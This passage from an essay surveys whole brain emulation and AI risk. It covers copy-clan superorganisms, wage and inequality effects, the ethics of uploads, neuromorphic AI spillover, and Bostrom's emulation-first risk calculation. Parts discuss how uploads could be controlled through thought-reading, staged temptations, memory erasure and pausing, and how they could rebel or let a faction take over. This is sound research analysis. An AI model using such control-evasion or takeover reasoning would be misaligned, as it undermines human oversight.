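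It would also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy by striking first, but would lose 90% of its population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would find that unbearable, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on the hardware it captured, so the loss would be no worse to it than the usual deletion and replacement of copies.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson linked Shulman's paper to Yudkowsky's prediction that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson instead expects many clans of copies to compete. Shulman argues that competition would also be dangerous, because it would push every group to accept changes that raised its output, even if they risked insanity or a change of values. He thinks superorganisms make a takeover by someone with bad values more likely and a ruinous free-for-all less likely. He recommends choosing, testing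 and training the earliest uploads very carefully.

Competition would also lower wages. If employers could copy a good worker, they would keep doing so until the worker's pay covered only the cost of the computer. In Hanson's book, ordinary humans stop working and live off their investments, so people without investments would struggle. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects enhanced uploads to create extreme inequality, and notes that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

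By today's estimates, none of these dangers is close. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, while an hour of an upload's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed. Assigning one upload to watch each person in a country of 10 million would take 200 billion chips. These dangers depend on uploads becoming far cheaper, which would also make them useful in large numbers.

Genetic enhancement concentrates power much more slowly, and each person's advantage stays in their own body. But a few thousand people with IQs above 145 working for one government would still give it a considerable advantage, which rival governments would notice.

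### What people would owe an upload

Many of the safeguards above would be serious crimes if done to a human being. Overseers would read the upload's thoughts, deceive it with staged temptations, erase its memories and delete it.

Nobody can prove whether an upload would be conscious. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which people would assume that an emulated animal can feel whatever the original could. Researchers would then need as good a reason to hurt a virtual mouse as to hurt a real one, and they would probably run many faulty virtual mice before they got one right. The first human uploads might also be damaged. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg says they might have rights but "have existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes.

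Gizmodo also discusses whether an upload would have a right to live in real time. If its owner ran it at a thousandth of human speed, 40 years would pass in what felt to it like two weeks, and its friends would be old or dead.

Some volunteers might consent to deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who held the first view might not mind being deleted as long as another copy kept running. But a copy could change its mind after it started running, and modern law doesn't let people sell themselves into slavery.

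Giving uploads rights would make them harder to control. If an upload had a right not to be paused, overseers would lose their best tool for controlling it, and if it could vote, it could win elections by copying itself. But an upload without rights would have good reason to rebel, and as a human being it would understand what its owners were doing to it.

### Brain-like AI as a by-product

Researchers who want to emulate a whole brain will have to emulate parts of one first, and someone could use those parts to build AI. Bostrom calls this *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. He suspects it would be worse than ordinary AI because it might have neither a person's compassion nor a clean design that its makers could understand.

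*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true upload would be very good but that people shouldn't try to make one. Most projects would solve somewhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation, which would be bad. For example, once one laboratory could run a good emulation of a mouse's brain, another could multiply its cortex many times and train the result like any other AI. A single secret project might go all the way to a human upload, but in this view its methods would probably leak. A company called Flourish, with $500 million in funding, is already looking for what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm".

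Others expect less spillover from emulation research to AI. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, published by Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, reports a discussion in which Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation need not speed up AI much, because copying a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. The essay counters that every practical proposal for emulating a human brain relies on some understanding to reduce the copying needed.

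Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, takes a position between them. He agrees that a project aiming at a full emulation would probably produce brain-like AI first, but he wants more work on connectomes because they could help explain the brain's innate drives. In his view, the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method that thousands of studies have already examined, and a map of its wiring would reveal more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns. Innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion, are found in deeper regions, in a few thousand small groups of neurons. Scientists carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to describe them all. A connectome would help them choose the most important groups, and might show how to build an AI that cares about people.

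If a ban stopped companies from training stronger models, emulation research could become the main source of new methods. One reader thought the issue barely mattered because AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from neuroscience, which is a reasonable view today, when there is no ban.

The ban's compute limits might not catch a brain-like program. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 30 years of learning would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just within the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A treaty that encouraged uploading would therefore have to restrict some neuroscience too.

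### Emulation first or AI first

Uploads would not remove the danger from AI, because people could still build it afterwards. Bostrom expects mature AI to be the more powerful technology. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon similarly calls emulation an unstable resting point that might help people build safe AI. In Hanson's scenario, the "age of em", when emulations dominate the economy, lasts only a year or two of calendar time.

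Bostrom therefore compares one dangerous transition with two. If *a* is the risk from introducing uploads and *b* is the risk from introducing AI afterwards, the total risk with uploads first is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Uploads are worth having first only if this is lower than *c*, the risk from introducing AI without them. The table shows how low *b* would have to be.

| Risk from AI without uploads (*c*) | If uploads carry a 5% risk, *b* must be below | If uploads carry a 20% risk, *b* must be below |
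|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | No value is low enough |
| 20% | 16% | No value is low enough |
| 50% | 47% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore accept uploads if they would make AI even slightly safer. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should want uploads only if they are quite safe and would about halve that risk.

Uploads might well make AI safer. They would be closer to AI in speed and numbers than ordinary people are, so they might control it better. They could also give the leading project more time for safety research. With a six-month lead, uploads running at five times human speed could do two and a half years of research before a rival caught up, and at 1,000 times they could do 500 years of it. But Bostrom doesn't put much weight on uploads being closer to AI, because the gap might still be wide.

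The calculation also has to include the chance that a push for uploads produces neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary AI carries a 50% risk and neuromorphic AI 70%, while uploads carry 10% and reduce the later risk from AI to 30%. If uploads come first, the total risk is 37%. Pushing for uploads would still be a mistake if it had more than about a 40% chance of producing neuromorphic AI, so anyone who recommends emulation needs some estimate of that chance.

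*Superintelligence 27*, notes from the same reading group, lists reasons someone might favour promoting emulation. These include being pessimistic about controlling AI, worrying little about neuromorphic AI or the second transition, and expecting uploads and AI to arrive at about the same time. Hardly anyone expects them to arrive that close together without a halt. A halt could also let governments put off the second transition until they were ready. Byrnes suggests that uploads could make a ban easier to keep by doing the work people would otherwise want AGI for.

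### Enhancing many people slowly

Some supporters would reduce these dangers by uploading people with different values and temperaments and increasing their abilities together, in small, equal steps. If one of them became cruel or unstable, the others could notice and intervene. Each step would also give researchers time to look for changes in character.

Critics reply that ordinary people would still lose control of the group. Even well-meaning uploads could destroy humanity, either by accident, for example in a physics experiment, or because they had decided it was best to upload everyone. Defenders answer that more intelligent beings should be better at foreseeing accidents. That seems likely, but uploads running faster than humans would also have more time to cause one. A hundred uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 100,000 years of experience in a calendar year.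 If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe per year of experience, the group would have about a 10% chance of causing one in that calendar year. At five times human speed, the chance would be about 0.05%.

Keeping the members equally capable would be hard too. Any member who secretly took an extra step, or made a thousand copies of themselves, could dominate the others. The group would need limits on speed, copying and modification, with inspections to enforce them, much as a ban on AI would. Inspectors could examine an upload's software more closely than a person's mind, and Shulman's forgetful inspection teams could carry out some of the inspections. But governments would first have to agree on whom to upload, and Washington and Beijing would each want their own people in the group.

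Genetic enhancement would come closer to meeting these conditions without special rules. Children from many countries could grow up at the same time, and no group could get more than a generation ahead before others had a chance to respond. Access would still need to be wide, because if only one country or the rich could use it, the enhanced people would have much more in common with one another than with everyone else.
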